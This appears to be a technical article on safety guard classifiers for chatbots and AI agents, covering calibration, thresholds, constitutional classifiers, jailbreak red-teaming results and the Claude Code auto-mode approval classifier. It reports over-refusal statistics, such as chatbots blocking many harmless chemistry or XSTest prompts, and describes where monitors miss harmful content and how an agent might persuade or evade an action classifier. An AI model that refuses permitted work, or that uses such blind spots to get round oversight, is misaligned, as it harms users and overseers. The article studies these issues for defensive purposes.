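The average expected calibration error on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a HarmBench classifier. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor.

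The Llama Guards, WildGuard and both HarmBench classifiers tended to be overconfident, while the Aegis Guards and MD-Judge did not. The Llama Guards mostly erred by permitting harmful content. Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of the harmful prompts in WildGuard's test set and blocked 4% of the harmless ones.

Some of the miscalibration comes from underconfidence, however. On a set of 100 harmful prompts, the first Llama Guard missed 13% but had an ECE of 32.6%. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong decisions, so at least 19.6 points must have come from correct decisions made with too little confidence.

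Calibration on prompts was much worse for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. The average ECE of the six prompt classifiers was about 21% on the ordinary datasets and 51% on jailbreaks. ECE on responses stayed at about 20%. Liu and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks change the prompts more than the responses.

The ECE also depended on which chatbot wrote the response. For the first Llama Guard, it was 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. But each chatbot contributed only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples tend to inflate the ECE, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

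### Three ways to recalibrate

Liu and colleagues tried three methods that adjust the scores of a finished guard.

Temperature scaling divides s by a number T before applying the sigmoid. A temperature above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, which reduces overconfidence. Developers choose T by fitting the probabilities to a set of labelled examples.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard an input without content, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's built-in bias. It then divides the probabilities for each real text by these values and rescales the results to add up to 1. Llama Guard 3 gives a space a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it gives a text a 20% probability of harm, the corrected values are 0.20/0.095 = 2.11 for "unsafe" and 0.80/0.905 = 0.88 for "safe", which rescale to a 70% probability of harm. At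 a 50% threshold, the guard now blocks the text instead of permitting it. This is equivalent to lowering the threshold on the original probability from 50% to 9.5%.

Batch calibration works the same way, but divides by the average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled texts. This moves the threshold to the batch's average probability of harm. If nearly every text in the batch is harmful and the average is 90%, the guard permits a text with an 85% probability of harm.

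The table shows the average ECE on prompts, in percent.

| Guard model | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 |
| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
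| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

Contextual calibration slightly helped five of the six guards but failed badly for WildGuard. WildGuard gives an input of a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction is equivalent to flagging any prompt with more than a 0.5% probability of being harmful. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, and on those WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe, it rose from 33.8% to 58.7%. Batch calibration instead raised WildGuard's ECE on one of the all-harmful sets, from 6.3% to 30.6%, because it treated the high share of harmful prompts as a bias in the guard.

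For response classification, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of the nine guards, while contextual calibration raised it for seven. Temperature scaling worked better when the labelled examples resembled the test data. Fitting the temperature to a different dataset reduced the first Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's test prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%. Fitting it to 100 examples from WildGuard's training data reduced the ECE to 19.9%.

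### What a temperature can change

Temperature scaling never changes the sign of the score s, so it changes no decisions at a 50% threshold, but it can change many at a 1% threshold. For example, a score of −6 corresponds to a 0.25% probability of harm, so a guard with a 1% threshold permits the text. With a temperature of 2, the score becomes −3 and the probability 4.7%, so the guard blocks the same text.

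A developer could get the same result without a temperature by lowering the threshold. A 1% threshold corresponds to a score of −4.6, and with a temperature of 2 it corresponds to an original score of −9.2. The temperature therefore matters when the developer fixes the probability threshold in advance, based on how harmful each kind of error would be. It makes no difference if the developer sets the threshold by counting errors on held-out texts, because the same texts end up on each side of the cut-off.

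Changing the temperature can't correct a wrong ranking. If a harmful text scores −7 and a harmless one scores −5, every threshold that blocks the first also blocks the second. Contextual and batch calibration can't fix this either, since they shift all scores by the same amount.

Some ranking errors arise because a guard bases its decision on the wrong part of the conversation. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama Guard 3 to classify a blank response, the average probability it gave to "safe" was 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones.

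### Newer guard models

Calibration is still a problem in newer guards. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on held-out benchmarks. The table shows five of them. The ranking score is the area under the precision–recall curve, where 100 means every harmful text ranks above every harmless one.

| Guard model | Ranking score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 13.8% |
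| WildGuard | 92.7 | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1 | 12.7% |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but had the highest ECE of the five. Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE than its predecessor and about three and a half times the average log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because the mix of datasets is different.

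Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and if it were safe, instead of predicting a verdict word. Its score s is the difference between the logarithms of these two probabilities. Every word therefore contributes to the score, which should make the guard less dependent on a few alarming words. The prompt also influences it less when it classifies a response. When the researchers attached the same 250 safe responses to unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share classified as unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

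Its probabilities assume that half of all texts are harmful. If only 1% are, Bayes' rule requires subtracting 4.6 from every score, so a score of 3 means a 17% probability of harm instead of 95%. Guards that predict a verdict word can have the same problem, because their training sets contain a much higher share of harmful texts than ordinary traffic does. A low ECE on a balanced benchmark therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration in use.

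Additional training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be robust to rewording cut their expected calibration error by 35–40% on one benchmark, but the error remained above 22%.

The threshold can be hard to adjust in guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, found that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically 0 or 1, so moving the threshold would change few verdicts. Na's own guard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, and rescaling with a single temperature reduced it to 1.5%. When this guard abstained on the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

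*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) measured how reasoning before answering affects a safety classifier built from Llama 3. Reasoning made the classifier more accurate overall. But when the threshold was set so that it wrongly blocked at most 1% of harmless texts, it caught only 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. In one example, a related model's estimate of the probability that a safe prompt was harmful rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote its reasoning. If 2% of harmless texts score near 100%, keeping wrongful blocks to 1% requires a threshold so high that most harmful texts also fall below it.

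Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than using its logits. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model, caught 30.6% of harmful texts at a 1% false-block rate using its logits and 10.0% using its stated confidence. Telling a model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped when it reasoned first, but didn't close the gap overall.

### Thresholds on new traffic

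A developer can avoid relying on calibrated probabilities by setting the threshold on a sample of harmless prompts, as with an anomaly detector. This works only if future prompts resemble the sample. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this method on detectors that look for jailbreaks in a chatbot's internal activity. They used 200 harmless prompts from a curated dataset to set thresholds meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. One detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chatbot. Sample size didn't explain the gap, because thresholds set on equally small samples of real-user prompts produced fewer false blocks.

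Setting the threshold on real-user prompts brought the false block rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But for Llama 2, the average detection rate over 12 kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the detector's earlier success had depended on blocking more harmless prompts than the developer had planned.

Some of these missed prompts scored just below the threshold. For one kind of jailbreak, the detector caught 11.4% of prompts at a false-block rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Lowering the threshold slightly fixes this kind of failure, if the developer accepts the extra false blocks, but it doesn't help when the detector fails to score harmful prompts above harmless ones.

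*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) found both problems in safety classifiers for combined images and text. With thresholds carried over from another benchmark, the classifiers blocked up to 79.5% of harmless inputs. New thresholds reduced this to about 5%, but the classifiers ranked a dangerous input above a harmless one only 48% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

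A guard's confidence scores also transfer poorly to new data when developers use them to decide which cases to send to a person. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained without a special calibration step. At a threshold that let it decide at least 80% of development cases by itself, it decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three unseen benchmarks. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to predict whether a guard's decision is right, and even the best calibrated model had an ECE of about 21% on unfamiliar datasets.

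### Checking a whole region at once

Tests on sample texts can't show how a guard treats every text that resembles them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove it for a whole region. They trained three classifiers to detect harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each network turns a text into a list of numbers x₁ to x_d, and its last layer calculates

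s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where the weights w and the constant b are fixed after training. The sigmoid then turns s into a probability.

The researchers enclosed the number lists of 10,000 known toxic texts in a box, which gives each coordinate xᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. They then checked whether the classifier would block every point in the box. This takes only one calculation:

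1. Each term wᵢxᵢ depends on a different coordinate, so its minimum can be found separately. It is at lᵢ if wᵢ is positive and at uᵢ if wᵢ is negative.
2. Together, these values form one corner of the box, where s is as low as it can be anywhere inside.
3. The sigmoid always rises with s, so this corner also has the lowest probability of harm. If the classifier blocks the corner, it blocks the whole box.

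Suppose a classifier gives each text a score s = 2x₁ − x₂, and three toxic texts lie at (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 4). Each scores 2, which means an 88% probability of harm. The smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the score is −2 and the probability is 12%. At a 50% threshold, the box fails the test even though the classifier blocks all three texts. To reduce this problem, Kezins and colleagues rotate the box to fit the data. The three points lie on a line, so the rotated box shrinks to a segment where every point scores 2, and it passes.

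In the experiments, all three classifiers failed, both with a single box and when the researchers divided the texts into clusters with a box for each. The single boxes had to fail because some of the toxic texts used to build them already scored below the classifiers' thresholds. The lowest probabilities were 7% for BERT (threshold 48%), 0.2% for GPT-2 (threshold 37%) and 0.3% for Llama (threshold 80%). Simply running the classifiers on those texts would have revealed the same errors.

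Even without such texts, a failed test wouldn't prove that the classifier permits any harmful text, because a box may contain points that no real text produces, and the researchers can't turn a point back into words to check. In a separate check, GPT-2's single box contained at least 44 of 100 new harmless texts, so a classifier could pass the test only by blocking those texts too. Llama's box contained only 23% of new toxic texts, so passing the test would have left most of them uncovered.

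The second method describes the toxic texts with one or more bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The last layer turns each of these into a Gaussian distribution of scores with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, where μ is the centre of the original distribution and Σ describes its spread. A standard formula then gives the share of scores above the threshold. For example, if the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, 91% of them lie above a 50% threshold. With several distributions, the result is the weighted average of their shares.

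This certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT with thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error. The researchers also tried thresholds low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a test set. Coverage rose to 98% for GPT-2 and 100% for BERT, while Llama's threshold and coverage stayed the same. But GPT-2 blocked 83 of 100 harmless texts instead of 25, and BERT blocked 59 instead of 6.

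These percentages describe the fitted distributions, which real texts may not follow. For example, BERT's 100% coverage applies at a threshold of 13%, but one of the toxic texts used to fit its distribution had a probability of 7%.

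## Training examples and the boundary of content classifiers

The training examples largely determine which texts a guard model ranks as more dangerous than others. Adjusting the model's threshold doesn't change that ranking. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained three versions of a guard model, LR-Guard, each on a different public dataset of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. All three started from the same Llama 3.1 model and used the same training method. The table shows each version's errors on the test prompts from all three datasets, with one training run per version.

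| Training data | Aegis 2.0: false blocks | Aegis 2.0: false permits | WildGuardMix: false blocks | WildGuardMix: false permits | ToxicChat: false blocks | ToxicChat: false permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.5% | 9.7% | 17.9% | 12.1% | 4.4% | 13.8% |
| WildGuardMix | 40.1% | 6.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| ToxicChat | 12.4% | 27.8% | 6.6% | 37.4% | 1.4% | 14.6% |

The version trained on WildGuardMix blocked 40% of the harmless Aegis prompts. The version trained on ToxicChat blocked 12%, but it missed more than four times as many of the harmful ones. Some of these errors may be disagreements about labels, because the datasets may define "unsafe" differently, so a developer's choice of dataset also determines which definition the classifier learns.

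### From written lists to a classifier

Developers can also write down what they want to block and have a language model generate the training examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, used this method to stop people from getting help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content.

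Their main example covers chemical weapons. The forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list has three parts:

- harmless chemistry, such as the properties of cleaning products or experiments for school
- harmless topics outside chemistry, such as game theory or making a sandwich
- harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing scams

Phishing is on the permitted list because this classifier is only meant to stop chemical weapons. Stopping other harmful requests depends on the chatbot's own training to refuse them.

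Some permitted entries use words from the forbidden list in a harmless context. For instance, both lists mention purification, but the permitted entry is about natural gas. Training on examples like this should make the classifier less likely to block text just because it contains the word.

The researchers turned the lists into classifiers in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote prompts for the categories on both lists.
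2. It also wrote responses to them, and another model removed any refusals.
3. A program produced variations of these texts, for example by translating or rewording them, and kept the original labels.
4. The researchers added a pool of ordinary harmless texts collected from contractors.
5. They trained one language model to check prompts and another to check responses.

Step 3 builds in the assumption that translating or rewording a text doesn't change whether it is dangerous. The classifier can then apply what it learned from an English example to a French prompt it wasn't trained on.

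After each token (a word or part of a word) the chatbot writes, the response classifier estimates whether the complete response will be harmful, and the software stops the response once this score exceeds a threshold. A single high-scoring passage can therefore end a long harmless answer. The software can also stop a response too late. In a test on 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, harmful information appeared before the cut-off in about 1.2% of cases.

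The prompt classifier's instructions also require it to flag, by default, any conversation that it can't understand at all and any in which the user tries to teach the chatbot a cipher, whatever the content. Its designers accepted that the cipher rule would block some harmless conversations, such as a puzzle with a secret code.

In automated tests that included kinds of attack not found in the training data, the chatbot refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them.

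### How harmless examples reduce false permits

Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers without the examples from the permitted list, but kept the contractors' harmless texts. Including the permitted-list examples made the classifiers more than 40% better at catching attacks.

Harmless training examples help a classifier catch harmful texts because the developer sets the threshold by limiting false blocks. Suppose harmful texts score evenly between 50 and 100, and the developer accepts blocking 1% of harmless texts. If only 1% of harmless texts score above 60, the threshold can be 60, and the classifier catches 80% of harmful texts. A classifier trained on little harmless chemistry may give chemistry homework questions scores of 90 or more. If those questions make up 1% of harmless texts, the threshold has to rise to 90, and the classifier catches only 20% of harmful texts.

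Removing any one of the three parts of the permitted list also made the classifiers worse, particularly the one that checks responses. A classifier needs examples of harmless chemistry, not just general conversation, to learn where the forbidden chemistry begins, and it needs examples from other subjects to learn to ignore them.

Training examples close to the boundary can make a classifier worse if their labels are unreliable. The researchers had also automatically generated attacks and supposedly harmless prompts, but they left both out of the training data for the chemical-weapons classifiers because the "harmless" prompts were too similar to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy.

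Examples from earlier training also affect what a classifier blocks. Classifiers built from a raw language model worked better than those built from the same model after it had been trained to be a harmless assistant. According to the paper, an assistant may have learned to treat every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the classifiers' constitution forbids only discussions connected with chemical weapons.

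### False blocks by subject

The researchers measured false blocks on ordinary conversations and on chemistry. The rows for conversations count only blocks beyond the chatbot's own refusals.

| Material | False blocks |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| 1,000 conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.50% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26.05% |

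MMLU is a multiple-choice test that covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA is a set of much harder, graduate-level science questions. The classifiers blocked about a quarter of the GPQA chemistry questions, although these have no connection to weapons.

The effect on ordinary traffic was a small increase of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant. This average barely reflects the effect on advanced chemistry questions, because few people ask them. If one conversation in 1,000 contained a question like those in GPQA, blocking 26% of them would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall rate, even though chemists would notice the blocks.

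Sharma and colleagues attribute the false blocks on GPQA mainly to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. Their evidence is that larger classifiers generally made fewer false blocks on both sets of questions. But they compared the classifiers at thresholds where each caught 20% of attacks, which doesn't directly show how much a larger classifier would help at a practical threshold. The permitted list may also have contributed, because many of its chemistry entries describe household products, industry or high-school lessons, which resemble MMLU questions more than GPQA questions.

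An earlier prototype, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, had far more false blocks. It refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it unusable. But none of the 405 people Anthropic invited to attack it reported a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions, despite a reward of up to $15,000 and an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts. This was true even when the researchers counted answers with only half the detail of an unguarded model's.

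The researchers then expanded the permitted list, set new thresholds and improved the training data. Classifiers trained this way on the prototype's constitution refused about 1.74% of traffic and also stopped more of the attacks collected earlier. Because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the expanded permitted list. The attackers had designed those attacks for the prototype, so the new version might do worse against people who targeted it directly.

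### The 2026 successor

A classifier that reads only responses has to treat identical responses the same way, even if one answers a harmless question and the other a dangerous one. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a classifier to read the response together with the prompt. They compared it with the older design after setting both to block 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats.

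Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new design's rate was about half the old one's, but the difference could easily be chance, because at the old rate testers would have found only about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries.

The new classifier took about 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a less compute-intensive one in front of it. In one version, this first classifier sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger one and permitted the rest. Its false alarms don't block anyone, because only the stronger classifier can refuse a request. But if the first classifier permits something harmful, the stronger one never checks it. The researchers therefore chose a threshold at which the first classifier flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

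In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates its score from the chatbot's internal activity. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is 87% below the earlier 0.38%, although the two figures come from different chatbots and traffic. In about 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak (a method that works on most forbidden questions). Frequent false blocks in a rare subject can still occur despite an overall rate of 0.05%. Anthropic lists targeted examples near the boundary between permitted and forbidden content as a possible improvement.

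Despite these improvements, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay announcing the pause, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

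### Alarming words

If a word appears mainly in harmful training examples, a classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as evidence of harm. It may then block an unseen harmless text that uses the word in a different sense.

Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem in their probe by averaging its scores over a sliding window of tokens during training. Suppose one token in a ten-token window scores 9 and the other nine score −2. The average is −0.9, which is below zero, so the single high score doesn't make the passage count as harmful. Several high-scoring tokens in a row would still make it count as harmful.

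XSTest, a 2024 benchmark, measures how classifiers and chatbots handle alarming words. It contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones for comparison. In one harmless prompt, a student asks how not to "bomb" a test. A model can't do well on both sets by blocking everything with alarming words or by permitting everything.

Two guard models from 2026 compare harmless and harmful interpretations of a prompt before classifying it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduced ARBITER, which writes the best case for each interpretation and then a comparison of the two. LR-Guard learned from ARBITER to carry out these steps without writing them out, which made it about 19 times as fast when processing one prompt at a time.

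The table shows results for versions of ARBITER and LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix, and for several other guards, whose false-block rates are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| Guard model | False blocks on XSTest | False permits on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| GradSafe | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| RLShield (Llama 2) | 11.6% | 3.5% |
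| RLShield (Llama 3.1) | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| ARBITER | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Llama Guard 3 had the fewest false blocks but missed one harmful prompt in five. ARBITER and LR-Guard kept both error rates below 5%. They differed by only two harmless prompts and three harmful ones, which is too few to show which is better.

A classifier that blocks few harmless prompts on XSTest can block many more of other kinds. The WildGuardMix version of LR-Guard blocked 4% of harmless prompts on XSTest but 40% on Aegis 2.0. It blocked 9% on WildJailbreak, whose harmless prompts resemble jailbreaks in style.

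### Contrasting pairs

Training on harmful examples alone can make a model refuse far more than its developers intended. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot, Qwen3-8B, to refuse requests for political manipulation while answering ordinary questions about politics. The chatbot had to learn the same kind of boundary that a separate guard would.

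Training on examples of refusals about a single topic raised the chatbot's refusal rate for manipulative requests from 9% to 85%. It also reduced unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks from 26% to 0.1%. However, the chatbot then refused 74% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with 2% before training, so much of its apparent safety may have come from refusing anything that sounded dangerous.

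Training on contrasting pairs of requests, which share a topic but differ in what the user wants to do, can move the boundary back. For example, one request might ask how postal voting works, and the other might ask for a misleading message that discourages people from voting by post. The model can't separate the two by topic, so it has to use the difference in purpose.

The researchers added about 5,000 harmless counterparts of harmful requests to the training data. They then tested the chatbot on 1,539 new pairs.

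| | Without harmless counterparts | With harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful requests not refused | 8.1% | 12.3% |

On the test pairs, the added examples prevented about 443 false blocks but caused 64 more false permits. With equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, the change is worthwhile only if a false permit is less than about seven times as bad as a false block. If a false permit is 99 times as bad, harmless requests near the boundary must outnumber harmful ones by more than about 14 to 1 for the change to be worthwhile. The test pairs can't be used to estimate the actual ratio because they were designed to contain equal numbers of each.

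A different set of harmless examples contains nearly 12,000 prompts that sound dangerous because they use alarming words. Adding them to the refusal training sharply reduced false blocks on XSTest. The paper is inconsistent about the effect on false permits. According to its main text, unsafe responses on the general benchmarks also decreased, but according to a figure caption, harmful compliance rose from near zero.

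The answers in the training data also affect the boundary. In one comparison, the researchers kept nearly the same harmless prompts but replaced answers from an outside dataset with answers that the chatbot wrote and another model checked. False blocks on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe responses rose modestly. All the main results concern one topic and one chatbot, so other subjects may need a different mixture.

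### Errors in real conversations

A benchmark reveals only the kinds of mistakes its designers thought to include. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) looked for unexpected mistakes in real use of Claude.ai. Their system, also called Clio, uses language models to summarize conversations, group similar ones and describe each group, so analysts can find patterns without reading millions of chats.

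The researchers used it to check several of Anthropic's safety classifiers, which covered a much wider range of harms than chemical weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating in each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Low ratings with many flags suggested false blocks, and high ratings with few flags suggested false permits. A flag doesn't always stop a conversation, so a false block here is a classification error that may not have led to a refusal.

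The classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and job applications. The researchers suspect that the personal information in these documents resembled attempts to target or track someone. Other false alarms came from programming questions about security or networks, requests to choose profile pictures, and descriptions of fights in the game Dungeons & Dragons, which use many violent words, such as those for weapons and damage, but involve no real harm.

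Groups like these can supply new entries for a permitted list. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues reduced false blocks by adding the categories that an earlier classifier had blocked too often and retraining it.

Clio also found harmful content that the classifiers had missed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit texts, although Anthropic's rules forbid these too. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The unflagged conversations may not all have been violations, and the chatbot may have refused some of those requests.

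More training examples don't help if the classifier never receives the content. Zhang, Guan and colleagues found in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) that a text-only guard permits anything that arrives in a form it cannot read, whether harmful or harmless.

Clio's comparison relies on Claude's ratings being correct, so it can't reveal when both Claude and the classifiers misjudge the same kind of conversation in the same way. Clio also identifies patterns across many conversations, so it isn't useful for finding a single dangerous one.

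## Guard models that approve AI agents' actions

A content classifier judges what a chatbot writes, but an AI agent also calls tools, which are programs that let it run commands, send messages or change records. A guard model for agents either decides whether to permit a tool call before it runs or judges a whole trace, which is the record of an agent's instructions, tool calls and results.

### Why agents produce more unseen situations

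Agents can combine tools in far more ways than any training set can cover. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 generated traces that use 1,954 different tools and average about nine turns. That many tools allow about 7.5 billion sequences of three calls, even without counting each call's possible arguments. In some of these traces, a risk planted early causes harm only several turns later, so a guard that checks each step separately can miss it.

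The same action can also be right or wrong depending on what the user authorized. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested guards on 40 scenarios, each built around one operation, such as a money transfer or a code deployment. Each operation appeared in two contexts where the agent had permission and two where it didn't, for example because someone had withdrawn that permission. A guard therefore couldn't succeed by learning that transfers are risky.

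Qwen3Guard, a chat guard with a fixed list of harmful content, permitted all 80 authorized requests but also 72 of the 80 unauthorized ones. Two models that received the authorization rules in writing, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, classified all 160 requests correctly.

These two models did differ on 1,215 harder requests taken from public examples for access-control software. Of the 767 permitted requests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly denied 10 and Safeguard wrongly denied 174. One of Safeguard's wrong denials kept a user from viewing an expense claim she had submitted. Qwen3.5-27B also wrongly approved one of the 448 forbidden requests, which let a user open a folder because he owned a document inside it.

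### From chat to agent traces

The table shows how several models classified the ATBench traces, of which 503 are safe and 497 are unsafe. The false-block rates are calculated from the published precision and recall. They are approximate, because the first four models' published accuracies are about one percentage point higher than their precision and recall imply.

| Model | Type | False blocks | False permits |
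|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | chat guard | under 1% | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | chat guard | under 1% | 96.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | chat guard | 17% | 69.1% |
| ShieldAgent | agent guard | 58% | 18.6% |
| AgentDoG | agent guard | 61% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general model | 18% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | general model | 40% | 12.9% |

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 permitted nearly everything. The two agent guards caught most unsafe traces but blocked about 60% of the safe ones. All the models judged complete traces, so they had more information than a guard that must decide before each action.

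Results also vary between agents. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 60% of the unsafe traces in a set for the agent OpenClaw and 90% in a set for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two sets contain different cases, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

*UniGuard* describes a way to train a guard on several views of the same event. The researchers took 1,000 labelled cases from public datasets of prompts and responses and used a language model to rewrite them as longer conversations, agent traces, and traces of several agents working together. A leak of private data might appear as a direct request in one view and as a tool call in another.

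The training adds two terms to the ordinary classification objective. The first rewards the guard for representing views of the same case similarly and views of different cases differently. After training, a view's closest match in another format came from the same case 40% of the time, compared with 3% for the original guard. The second term compares the guard's confidence on one view with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. It ignores differences of up to 5 percentage points and, beyond that, penalizes overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence.

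The researchers tested the guard on ATBench and on two benchmarks in which the guard must apply a written policy. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Guard model | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B (starting point) | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| PolicyGuard | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| AgentDoG | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| UniGuard without the similarity term | 42.6 | 37.6 | 64.4 |

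PolicyGuard, trained to detect policy violations, did very well on PolicyGuardBench but failed on ATBench. UniGuard did not collapse like this, and its scores on ordinary prompts and responses hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from the agent views. Leaving out single-agent traces lowered the ATBench score to 62.4, while leaving out prompts lowered it only to 66.2.

The F1 scores don't show how many unsafe traces UniGuard missed or how many safe ones it blocked, and the paper doesn't report the two separately. A guard that blocked every ATBench trace would also score 66.4, as would a far more useful one that missed 40% of the unsafe traces and blocked about 20% of the safe ones. ATBench may also be more familiar than its format suggests, because it and the generated agent traces both use 14 failure modes and label each unsafe trace by source of risk, failure mode and harm.

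### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In March 2026, Anthropic launched an alternative in which a classifier makes these decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026).

Fixed rules first allow edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model with written instructions.

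The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving an action, and it removed the results because they may contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one it made up, and must make the same decision in both cases if the agent tries to cancel that job. A camera-based filter has the same problem when it receives the same latent for two different scenes.

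When Anthropic added the explanations and results to the classifier's input, the classifier caught fewer actions that went beyond the user's request. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for.

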